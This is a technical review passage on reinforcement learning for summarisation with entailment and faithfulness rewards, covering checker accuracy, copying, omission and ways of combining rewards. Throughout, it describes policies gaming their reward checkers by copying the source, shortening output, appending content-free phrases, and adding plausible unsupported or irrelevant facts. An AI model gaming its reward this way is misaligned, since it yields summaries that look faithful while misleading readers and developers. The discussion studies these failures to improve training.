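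They also used the classifier in two ways without reinforcement learning. "Filtered" training discarded the 40% of XSum's training pairs whose reference failed the entailment test. "Labelled" training kept all the pairs but added a phrase to each article indicating whether its reference had passed. After training, the model always received the phrase for a pass.

| XSum, 11 billion parameters | Entailed | ROUGE-1 | Words also in source | Length in tokens |
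|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 45.3 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| Filtered | 74.5% | 43.8 | 69.2% | 20.7 |
| Labelled | 71.6% | 45.2 | 69.8% | 20.9 |
| Strong anchoring | 83.2% | 44.8 | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| Weak anchoring | 94.7% | 41.8 | 75.0% | 17.7 |

Strong anchoring beat filtering on both entailment and ROUGE. Filtering only removes bad examples, while reinforcement learning also penalises the model's own mistakes. The score on Q², a separate check based on questions and answers, also rose, from 41.1 to 48.4 with strong anchoring and to 54.8 with weak anchoring.

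Each run of the experiment took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the search for good settings took 24 runs.

### What human readers found

The entailment figures come from the same classifier that supplied the reward. For an independent judgment, Roit and colleagues had three people rate each summary of 100 test articles. The raters answered four yes-or-no questions and had to answer "no" if they found even a slight fault. The table leaves out comprehensibility, which was at least 96% for every system.

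| Share of "yes" answers | Fully supported | Main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Filtered | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Strong anchoring | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Weak anchoring | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| XSum reference | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The margins of error are about 5 points, or perhaps a little more because three ratings of the same summary are not independent. The gains from weak anchoring are far larger.

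The raters were much stricter than the classifier. They accepted 56.6% of the weakly anchored policy's summaries, while the classifier accepted 94.7%. The gap was similar before reinforcement learning, when the raters accepted 27.3% and the classifier 63.9%. With weak anchoring, both figures rose by about 30 points, so the policy did not merely learn to score well with the classifier. With strong anchoring, the raters' figure rose by 12 points and the classifier's by 19.

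Salience, the share of summaries that captured the main idea, rose while ROUGE fell. Judged by ROUGE, the weakly anchored policy had lost important content, but the raters found the opposite. The rating questions overlap somewhat, because under the instructions a summary could fail on the main idea if it contradicted the article in key details, and invented details also made it less concise. More faithful summaries would therefore have done better on salience and conciseness even with the same choice of content. Even so, the references did no better on salience than the imitation-trained model, so there was little reason to match them more closely.

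### Where the conflict with ROUGE comes from

The same method had a different effect on the Reddit posts of TL;DR. With weak anchoring, entailment rose from 94.1% to 99.4%, while ROUGE-1 barely changed, from 36.8 to 36.6. The summaries became about one token shorter. Roit and colleagues also applied this policy to CNN/Daily Mail without further training. It scored 95.0% on entailment and 31.3 on ROUGE-1, compared with 92.5% and 31.7 for the imitation-trained model.

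A model that imitates TL;DR's references already writes summaries that the classifier nearly always accepts, so the reward rarely trains it to leave out content that appears in a reference. The reward does this often on XSum. This suggests that faithfulness and overlap conflict mainly because references contain unsupported content, not because faithful summaries must use different words.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the policy had only six points of entailment to gain on TL;DR. On XSum, going from imitation to strong anchoring lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.03 points for each point of entailment gained, about the same rate as on TL;DR. Going from strong to weak anchoring lowered it by 0.26 points for each point gained. Much of the improvement in entailment therefore came with little loss of ROUGE-1, even on XSum. The strongly anchored policy probably dropped mostly guesses that didn't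 match the reference, and the weakly anchored one also dropped guesses that did.

### What the policy changed and what it missed

To see how the summaries became more faithful, Roit and colleagues followed the strongly anchored policy's summaries of 200 articles through training. They examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between consecutive saved versions of the policy, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". The sentence mostly kept its structure, and some cases had more than one kind of change.

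| Change | Cases out of 60 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detail dropped | 27 | Two people "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became two people "arrested" |
| Different claim | 16 | An official's statement that Boko Haram was no longer a threat became a denial that it was behind an attack |
| Vaguer wording | 13 | Astronauts who "landed in Florida" instead "returned to Earth" |
| Person or thing replaced | 8 | One footballer's name gave way to another's |

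The most common way to gain reward was therefore to include less in the summary. Leaving out a detail does no harm if the source doesn't support it, but the reward is just as high when the detail is correct and important.

This tendency was strongest in the smallest model. Roit and colleagues compared T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The two larger models' summaries stayed roughly the same length as before, while the smallest model's became half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a small policy is worse at meeting two objectives at once, and that a small anchor model is worse at assigning low probability to uninformative summaries. This collapse wasn't inevitable, since in the main results a model of the smallest size increased its share of entailed summaries from 52.4% to 79.9% while their average length fell only from 20.5 to 17.7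 tokens.

By majority vote, 39 of the weakly anchored policy's 100 rated summaries were still not fully supported by the article. Of these, 28 contained a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title, five contradicted the article, and five were largely invented. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, which Roit and colleagues accept as true, but the article did not mention his job.

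The classifier had accepted most of the summaries with small additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts from its own training as well as on the article. If so, a reward meant to penalise unsupported additions did not penalise plausible ones enough, and training gave the policy no incentive to stop making them.

### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

Checkers have improved since these experiments. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge whether a document supports a claim and to explain the verdict. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct verdict and another for an explanation that led an untrained model to the correct verdict. They tested it on 12 datasets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, here multiplied by 100.

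| Checker | All 12 datasets | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 |

XSum's summaries are still among the hardest to check. AlignScore's low figure for CNN/Daily Mail also weakens the results of Wang and colleagues, who used AlignScore as independent evidence on that dataset. However, a checker with a badly set threshold can still rank summaries well.

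Price matters as much as accuracy when a checker must score every sample in training. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. At those rates, scoring eight one-sentence summaries for each of 200,000 articles would cost about $130 with FaithLens and $20,000 with GPT-5.2. However, Si and colleagues tested FaithLens as a detector, not as a reward.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies using its own checker as a reward. The checker is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that marks the unsupported parts of a text. On human-labelled summaries, 81% of those it flagged contained a hallucination (precision), and it flagged 61% of those that did (recall), for an F1 of 69. GPT-4o had a precision of 50% and a recall of 86% on the same task. As a reward, GPT-4o would often penalise faithful summaries, while the smaller checker would miss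 about four in ten unfaithful ones.

Their faithfulness reward is 1 if the checker marks nothing, and otherwise minus the fraction of the text that is marked. If the checker marks six words of a 60-word summary, the reward is −0.1. Correcting three of them raises it to −0.05, and correcting the other three raises it to 1. The policy therefore gains little from partial corrections compared with removing every mark.

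Training on this reward alone reduced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's rate of hallucinated summaries from 7.3% to 0.7% on 831 documents. The checker that supplied the reward also measured these rates, so both figures leave out errors it cannot detect. The training also lowered the policy's scores on tasks unrelated to summarisation, from 17.0% to 9.7% on a creative-writing test and from 11.2% to 5.3% on a set of difficult general prompts.

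High accuracy on test data doesn't guarantee a useful reward. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four entailment checkers as rewards for a model that answers medical questions from retrieved documents. One, a medical language model, had reached 81% accuracy on entailment after further training, but when its raw word probabilities were used for scoring, it labelled over 97% of the claims neutral. Neutral claims added nothing to the reward, so the reward differed little between answers and provided almost no training signal. A checker based on GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, but led to extremely short answers.

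Ji and colleagues favour a small classifier whose verdicts were more varied, but they have little evidence that it led to better answers. The BERTScore against doctors' answers was 0.600 for this classifier, 0.591 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.599 for the checker that had labelled nearly everything neutral. The experiment shows more clearly that developers should look at a checker's verdicts on the policy's own output before training on them.

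Current checkers also disagree about which systems are faithful. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (Lin, Menke and colleagues, 2026) scored six systems that write abstracts for biomedical articles. AlignScore and MiniCheck both ranked the system that copied least as the most faithful. SummaC, an older checker based on entailment between sentences, ranked it fourth, behind three systems that copied long passages. A policy trained on SummaC's scores would probably learn to copy more than a policy trained on AlignScore's or MiniCheck's.

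## Is the gain real, or does the model copy, shorten and mislead the checker?

A policy trained on a checker's scores can raise them without becoming a better summariser. It can copy more of the source, leave out anything that might be wrong, or write false statements that the checker accepts. Researchers can detect copying by measuring extractiveness, and omission by measuring length and completeness. They need human ratings, or at least a checker not used in training, to find out whether the original checker accepts false statements.

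### How much faithfulness comes from copying?

Two common measures of extractiveness are coverage, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source, and density, the average length of the copied spans. If the source reads "The council closed the old bridge on Monday", the summary "The council closed the old bridge" has coverage of 100% and is a single copied span of six words. "On Monday the bridge closed" also has coverage of 100%, but its longest copied span is two words.

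Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, argue that a method deserves credit only if it is more faithful than an ordinary system that copies just as much. They measured the ordinary systems in four steps:

1. They sorted a dataset's training examples by the coverage of the reference summaries and split them into four groups.
2. They fine-tuned BART on each group separately, which gave four summarisers that copy to different degrees.
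3. Three crowdworkers judged whether the source supported each summariser's output on 200 articles. The share of "supported" verdicts is the faithfulness score.
4. They plotted faithfulness against coverage and joined the points. A method above this curve is more faithful than its copying explains.

One dataset was Gigaword, where a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. The last column below compares each method against the straight lines connecting the four points.

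| Gigaword | Coverage | Faithfulness | Distance from curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| All training data | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | −0.6 |
| DAE filtering | 78.2% | 86.3% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +2.5 |

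Loss truncation drops the training examples to which the model gives the lowest probability. DAE filtering trains only on the words that the checker DAE marks as supported. Both methods produced more faithful summaries than BART trained on all the data, but they also copied more, and neither rose above the curve. BART trained on only the third quarter was about as faithful and copied less. On the other dataset, the how-to articles of Wikihow, DAE filtering rose above the curve, but loss truncation again did not.

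The selector designed by Ladhak and colleagues beat the curve on both datasets. It scores summaries from the four quarter-trained models with a version of FactCC fine-tuned on the human judgements, then picks the least extractive summary that passes a threshold. A lead of 2.5 points is small for 200 articles, where the sampling error is between three and five points. When the human judgements were used directly to choose the summaries, 98% of those chosen were faithful, at a coverage of only 63.6%. The 98% is inflated because the same judgements were used to choose the summaries and to measure their faithfulness. Even so, nearly every article had a faithful summary with moderate copying.

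In the results of Roit and colleagues, reinforcement learning with weak anchoring mostly removed words that were not in the source. Multiplying the share of summary words that also occurred in the source by the average summary length gives about 15 copied words before training and 13 after it, while the other words fell from about seven to four. The copied share therefore rose even though the summaries contained slightly fewer copied words.

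### Do checkers reward copying?

Copied text is usually faithful, so even a perfect checker would tend to give it high scores. A checker that responds to the copying itself is less useful, because it cannot distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a false one. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) looked for this problem using human ratings of 16 summarisers on CNN/Daily Mail. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, a measure of copying, while DAE's correlated at 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone, which takes only string matching to compute, predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC.

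They then tested how often each measure identified the more faithful of two summarisers. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Pairs ranked correctly | All systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial checker | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The right-hand column covers only systems with a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. Their ratings lie close together, so some mistakes are unavoidable, but FactCC and DAE did worse than guessing. During training, a policy that is becoming more faithful without copying moves into this group, where the reward is least reliable.

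Durmus and colleagues proposed the adversarial checker in the last row as a remedy. While the network learns to recognise faithful summaries, a second output is trained to predict density from the network's internal representation. Training also changes the representation so that this prediction fails, which forces the checker to rely on something other than copied spans. The checker's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with density. Adversarial training raised the share of pairs in the right-hand column that the network ranked correctly from 27.7% to 59%, which is still weak.

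Li and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 when they considered the checker SummaC for summaries that each covered several news articles. SummaC sometimes scored the reference summaries below a prompted model's summaries. Some of the prompted summaries closely followed the first paragraph of the source, so their sentences had very high entailment scores, although a good summary would have combined information from all the articles.

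### Which errors do checkers miss?

A policy can mislead a checker without anything like a plan, because nothing in the reward discourages errors that the checker regularly misses.

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of human-labelled summaries and grouped them by the age of the summarisation model. For CNN/Daily Mail, the table shows each checker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores 50.

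| Checker | Older networks | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |
| SummaC, simple version | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

QAFactEval was the best checker on the oldest summarisers and among the weaker ones on the newest. Older summarisers often made obvious errors, such as repetition, which are easier to detect. About 70% of the labelled test summaries came from the older systems, so an average over the whole collection overstates how well a checker works on better models. On XSum there was no such trend, and several checkers did best on the newest group.

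Accuracy also varied with the type of error. On XSum, QAFactEval flagged 75% of the summaries that misstated an action or relation from the article, but only 55% of those with an invented name or other noun phrase. Invented noun phrases were the most common error in the sample. On CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval caught 79% of them. A reward based on it would fail to penalise nearly half of the XSum summaries with this error.

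### Do newer checkers have the same weaknesses?

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier that used only surface features such as word overlap. They then tested six factuality checkers, including AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, partly on summaries by large language models. All six did best on the summaries that the classifier classified correctly with high confidence, and worse on those it misclassified. Some of the difficult cases may have incorrect human labels, which would lower every checker's score.

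Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on training, used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. For most checkers, adding a random source sentence to the uncorrected summary raised the score disproportionately, often by at least as much as correcting the error. Appending a fixed phrase with no content also inflated many scores, in some cases by more than the difference between a less faithful and a more faithful model. A model could easily learn such a trick during reinforcement learning, since a single sample that happens to use it is enough to start reinforcing it.

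GPT-4o-mini's scores were largely unaffected by these additions but depended partly on facts it had learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace altered Wikipedia articles to contain a false claim and had the model score two summaries of each, one repeating the claim and one stating the real fact. Only the first is faithful to the altered article, but GPT-4o-mini scored the second higher in 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. The effect is small, but it supports what Roit and colleagues suspected, that their classifier accepted additions because they matched facts from its training.

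Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found similar weaknesses on science fiction stories, court judgments and collections of research papers. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms or using an equivalent negation. None of the six checkers they tested gave stable scores throughout. MiniCheck's scores changed least, though it had trouble with negations, while AlignScore's dropped sharply for paraphrased legal summaries. The checkers were also less reliable on sentences that resemble many parts of the source. Sentences that sum up a whole story do this, so a policy might earn a higher reward by reporting isolated details instead.

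Large language models also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test on summaries of novels, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on false events, identifying 79% of them, and GPT-5.2 did best on wrong numbers, identifying 83%.

### Who should check the checker?

Testing a policy with a second checker is easy, but that checker may make the same mistakes as the first. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that scoring a text without a reference amounts to using one language model to evaluate another. Such scores favour models similar to the evaluating model and can be biased against better texts, including those written by humans. The paper recommends using them to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to measure progress.

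*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) had several language models judge whether news articles in various languages supported their summaries. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. No prompted model matched the human labels on more than 74% of the summaries, so GPT-5 and Gemini must have both contradicted the human label on at least a fifth of them. A smaller model trained on human labels did better than any of the prompted ones, with a correlation of 0.59 against at most 0.50.

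Human ratings are therefore the best evidence that a gain is real. Roit and colleagues' raters confirmed a large improvement, although they accepted far fewer summaries than the classifier did. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, revising summaries with a detector's feedback reduced hallucinations and gave the best human ratings on every aspect of quality. In the same study, imitation training raised the number of unsupported medical conditions from 8 to 15 and of unsupported procedures from 2 to 11.

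### What happens when only precision counts?

A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong, and the smallest model of Roit and colleagues ended up with summaries half as long as the references. The clearest experiment on rewarding precision alone concerns long answers to factual questions, not summaries. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters using a program that splits an answer into claims and looks for support in Google results. It thus measures factuality instead of faithfulness. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims have support, the full reward is

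$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, W$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The logarithm rewards detail. *W* is meant to capture relevance and general quality. It is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over six test sets. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared the answers with the original model's.

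| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the answers became worse overall, though not less detailed. The added 1 in the formula may partly explain why they didn't lose detail, since a single correct claim earns only 1/2 and fifty earn 50/51. But at an earlier stage, when Chen and colleagues had the model imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers, the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

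The policy had instead learned to include correct but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by describing him as an immigration attorney, saying it had few details about his work, and listing correct facts about immigration law. Adding the reward for detail encouraged this further, so the answers with the highest precision had the lowest win rate.

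The relevance reward corrected the problem until the weight on detail became too large. By a rough calculation, when λ is 0.1, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds about 0.041 to the reward, which outweighs the reductions of about 0.011 and 0.009 from lower precision and win rate. Chen and colleagues had no human ratings, so the win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement. In a summary, the equivalent of these irrelevant facts would be minor details from the source, which a faithfulness checker would accept.

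### Can a reader answer questions from the summary?

A reward for completeness has to measure how much of the source's content the summary contains. One way is to compare the summary with a reference, but several groups have built rewards that need no reference.

Scialom and colleagues turned their test of filling in blanked-out names from the summary into a reward. The test gives two scores. One is the word overlap between the question-answering model's answer and the missing name ($QA_F$), and the other is the probability the model assigns to the correct name ($QA_{conf}$). On summaries from the 2017 experiment by Paulus and colleagues, $QA_{conf}$ had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of relevance and 0.33 with readability, compared with 0.18 and 0.13 for ROUGE-L. The reward was a weighted sum, with weights fitted to those ratings:

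$$R = 0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27\,QA_{conf} + 0.64\,QA_F$$

The reward therefore still included word overlap for articles that had a reference summary. In some runs, half the training articles had no reference summary, so their reward used only the two question scores.

| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-L | $QA_{conf}$ | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.4 | 40.1 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
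| ROUGE-L reward | 41.6 | 37.9 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Weighted sum | 37.9 | 41.4 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Weighted sum, half without references | 38.2 | 41.8 | 6.40 | 6.75 |

The question scores made the summaries more relevant to human readers. Adding articles without references increased relevance further, though readability fell somewhat. Human-written references scored 7.4 for relevance.

A policy could game this reward by including as many names as possible, each next to a few words from its original sentence. The reward also doesn't check what the summary says about a name. If the article states that Zac Goldsmith won the nomination, a summary saying he lost it would probably still lead the model to the right name.

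### Does the summary cover the same topics?

Li and colleagues compare topics instead of names. A language model lists *n* topic phrases for each source article and *m* for the summary, and another model turns the phrases into embeddings. With $M_{ij}$ for the similarity between source topic *i* and summary topic *j*, the program computes

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j M_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i M_{ij}$$

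*C* is high if every source topic has a close match in the summary, and *P* is high if every summary topic has one in the source. The topic reward is the harmonic mean of *C* and *P*, averaged over the source articles. A second reward, $e^{-|L-L^*|/L^*}$, compares the summary's length *L* with a target $L^*$. It is 1 at the target length and 0.37 at twice that length.

On Multi-News, the two rewards raised the ROUGE-1 of a model with half a billion parameters from 27.2 to 39.6, although training never used a reference summary. Length control probably accounts for some of this, because a model trained with the same length reward and a general score for human preferences reached 33.1. The topic measures rose modestly, *C* from 0.513 to 0.540 and *P* from 0.622 to 0.676. GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's summary over the original model's in 79 of 100 comparisons, and in 69 when the two summaries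 appeared in the opposite order.

The obvious way for a model to game this reward is to repeat topic words without conveying any information. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries and found no excessive repetition, which they attribute partly to the length reward. A summary can also cover the right topics but get the facts wrong. "The company cut 900 jobs" has the same topics as "The company cut 200 jobs", so this reward needs to be paired with a faithfulness check.

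### Can another model rebuild the source?

In SUMONE, Zhang and colleagues hide half of an AI agent's working history, in blocks of about 512 tokens, and have a second model reconstruct it from the summary and the visible text. For each hidden block *i* in the set Ω, a judge estimates how much of the original the reconstruction recovers ($r_i$) and how much of the reconstruction is correct ($p_i$). The reward for summary *S* is

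$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{max}}$$

where $L_{max}$ is the maximum length. The best value of λ was 0.1, so a summary of the maximum length loses 0.1 from a score that can reach 2. Doubling λ made the summariser discard too much, and the agents that used its summaries did worse.

The evaluation is more independent of the reward than in most of this work, because it measures how well agents perform tasks when they read the summary instead of their older history.

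| What the agent reads | Web research (F1) | Software tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 63% |
| Agent's own summary | 0.44 | 56% |
| Small model, prompted only | 0.29 | 51% |
| Small model, judged on summary quality | 0.41 | 54% |
| Small model, SUMONE reward | 0.48 | 59% |

The agents using SUMONE cost about a quarter as much to run as those given the full history. Training the same small model with a judge's assessment of the whole summary as the reward worked less well. On a separate memory test, the model trained this way scored 0.36, below the untrained model's 0.43, while SUMONE scored 0.47. The full history scored 0.77, so much information was still lost.

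Unlike the question and topic rewards, this one also discourages some false statements, because a false summary can lead to a false reconstruction and lower $p_i$. But it doesn't penalise an error that has no effect on a hidden block or that the visible text corrects. The summariser could also learn a shorthand that only the reconstructing model understands. That does not seem to have happened, since four other agent models also solved more software tasks with SUMONE's summaries than with their own.

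A harder problem is that every hidden block has the same weight, regardless of its importance. A page of routine program output counts as much as the user's instructions. In a report on a football match, the paragraph about the weather would count as much as the one with the score.

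## How can several rewards be combined, and what does each rule prefer?

Rewards based on topics or answerable questions also need a faithfulness check, and a faithfulness reward needs something to keep the summary informative. Each summary then has two or more scores, which developers must combine into one training signal. The rule they choose determines how far high overlap or completeness can make up for a false statement.

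### Taking turns

The combined radiology reward of 2019 added its parts with fixed weights. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, tried to avoid choosing such weights by training a pointer-generator on CNN/Daily Mail with a different reward from one batch of articles to the next.

One of their rewards is a version of ROUGE-L in which important words count for more. A small network assigns each word *w* a weight η(*w*). It learned these weights from Wikipedia sentences in which people had marked the answers to questions. With *M* for the matched words, *y* for the summary and *y*\* for the reference,

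$$P = \frac{\sum_{w \in M} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in y} \eta(w)}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{w \in M} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in y^*} \eta(w)}$$

Summary A is "The company cut 900 jobs in March", where the reference has "200". Weighting each number at 0.5 and every other word at 0.1 would lower A's score from 0.857 to 0.545. The faithful summary B, "Two hundred staff at the firm were dismissed", would still score almost nothing, because it shares only "the" with the reference.

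The other reward uses an NLI classifier *N*. It averages the probability that the reference entails each of the summary's *n* sentences, then multiplies by the relative length:

$$\text{Entail} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} N(y^*, s_j)\right) \times \frac{|y|}{|y^*|}$$

The length factor is there because very short sentences tend to get misleadingly high entailment scores. It has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference earns the same reward as one of the reference's length with only half the average entailment.

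The premise is the reference, not the source. Pasunuru and Bansal assumed that the source entails the reference, and therefore whatever the reference entails. This assumption is mostly reasonable for CNN/Daily Mail. On XSum, where about three quarters of the references contain unsupported material, the same reward would encourage a model to repeat the "2016" in the Goldsmith reference and give it little credit for a fact that the article states but the reference omits. Pasunuru and Bansal also tried the whole article as the premise, but it worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from much shorter premises.

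| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 39.41 | 36.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 |
| Entailment | 39.53 | 36.44 |
| Weighted ROUGE-L | 40.36 | 37.00 |
| ROUGE-L and entailment | 40.37 | 37.13 |
| Weighted ROUGE-L and entailment | 40.43 | 37.10 |

The gains are small. Adding entailment to the weighted ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.07. The mean entailment score was 27.21% after imitation, 28.23% with the ROUGE reward and 28.98% with the entailment reward, so the ROUGE reward produced more than half of the improvement in entailment. The classifier that measured these scores also supplied the entailment reward.

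Crowdworkers compared the final model with the original pointer-generator on 100 articles and preferred the final model for relevance, which included correctness, by 55 to 34. They did not compare it with the model trained on ROUGE alone, so we can't tell what the entailment reward contributed.

Alternating between two rewards still implies a choice of weights. Two small training steps in succession, one on each reward, have nearly the same effect as one step on their sum. The method therefore behaves much like a sum with equal weights, in which the reward that differs more between summaries has more influence.

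### Three summaries and four rules

Suppose a checker gives the false summary A an entailment probability of 0.02 and the faithful summary B a probability of 0.97. Their ROUGE-L scores, from the earlier comparison, are 0.857 and 0.133. A third summary, C, makes one supported and one unsupported statement, and scores 0.40 on ROUGE-L and 0.50 on entailment.

| | ROUGE-L | Entailment | Average | Minimum | Product |
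|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.857 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.133 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A weighted sum weights overlap by *w* and entailment by 1 − *w*. It picks A when *w* is above about 0.57 and B when *w* is lower. No weight makes it pick C, because C lies below the line from A to B on a graph of the two scores. With the same overlap, C would need an entailment probability above 0.62 to be picked at some weight.

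A weighted sum of two rewards can pick a compromise between two extreme outputs when the compromise lies above the straight line joining them. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three outputs, whose pairs of rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With equal weights, the third output scores 0.75 and the other two score 0.5 each.

A weighted sum trades overlap against entailment at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.6 on overlap and 0.4 on entailment, one point of overlap is worth 1.5 points of entailment. Summary A's lead of 0.724 in overlap is therefore worth 1.09 points of entailment. Entailment ranges only from 0 to 1, so A would score higher even if the source fully supported the other summary and did not support A at all.

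Taking the minimum of the two scores prevents one from compensating for the other, because raising the higher score doesn't change the reward. This rule picks C, which is only half supported. It also treats 0.4 as equally good on both scales, but a ROUGE-L of 0.4 is normal for a good summary of a news article, while an entailment probability of 0.4 suggests an error. For most faithful summaries, ROUGE-L is the lower score, so the minimum becomes an overlap reward and would rank B below a summary that scored 0.14 on both.

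C also has the highest product of the two scores. When scores are multiplied, doubling the overlap makes up for halving the entailment probability, and C has about half of B's entailment probability but three times its overlap.

One could also require an entailment probability above 0.9 and maximise overlap among the summaries that pass. Only B passes. This rule assumes that no amount of overlap can make up for an unsupported statement, which seems right if people will rely on the summary, since a reader of C can't tell which half to believe. Ladhak and colleagues' selector similarly took the least extractive summary above a threshold. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the checker, so a false summary that scores 0.91 counts as fully acceptable. In training, a pass-or-fail reward also gives no information about how to improve when every sampled summary fails.

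Whichever of these rules is used in training, the weight of the KL penalty also limits how far the policy can move towards the summary with the highest reward.

### Varying the weight between overlap and entailment

Wang, Kidambi and their co-workers tested the weighted sum on XSum, with a T5 model of 220 million parameters. Their method trains one model for all combinations of reward weights. The fullest version keeps a complete set of parameters for each reward and averages the sets according to the reward weights, which are drawn at random during training.

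To make the rewards comparable, they mapped ROUGE scores from 19 to 29 and entailment scores from −7 to 0 onto a scale from 0 to 1. If the entailment score is the logarithm of a probability, as in the reward of Roit and colleagues, then with equal weights one extra ROUGE point makes up for halving the probability of entailment. With weights of 0.8 on ROUGE and 0.2 on entailment, it makes up for dividing that probability by 16.

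One sample article shows how the weights on the two rewards change the summary. In it, a DJ called Cash recalls starting out in Canada 50 years ago and later joining the pirate station Radio London, where he met Kenny Everett. With a high weight on entailment, the model wrote that "a radio DJ" had marked the anniversary of his first broadcast. With a high weight on ROUGE, it wrongly named him "Kenny Cash" and wrongly placed his first show on Radio London.

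The other article reports the Super Bowl's television ratings. When entailment had the higher weight, the model wrote "The Super Bowl has attracted a huge audience". With equal weights, it wrote that 120.8 million people had watched "on Sunday". The article gives this figure as the peak audience and doesn't mention the day, but the reference does. The reference also gives an average audience of 114.4 million, which isn't in the article, so a faithful model could not have matched it.

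Wang and colleagues also used a reward of 90% entailment and 10% ROUGE in an experiment on the strength of the KL penalty. They included ROUGE to discourage the policy from gaming the entailment classifier.

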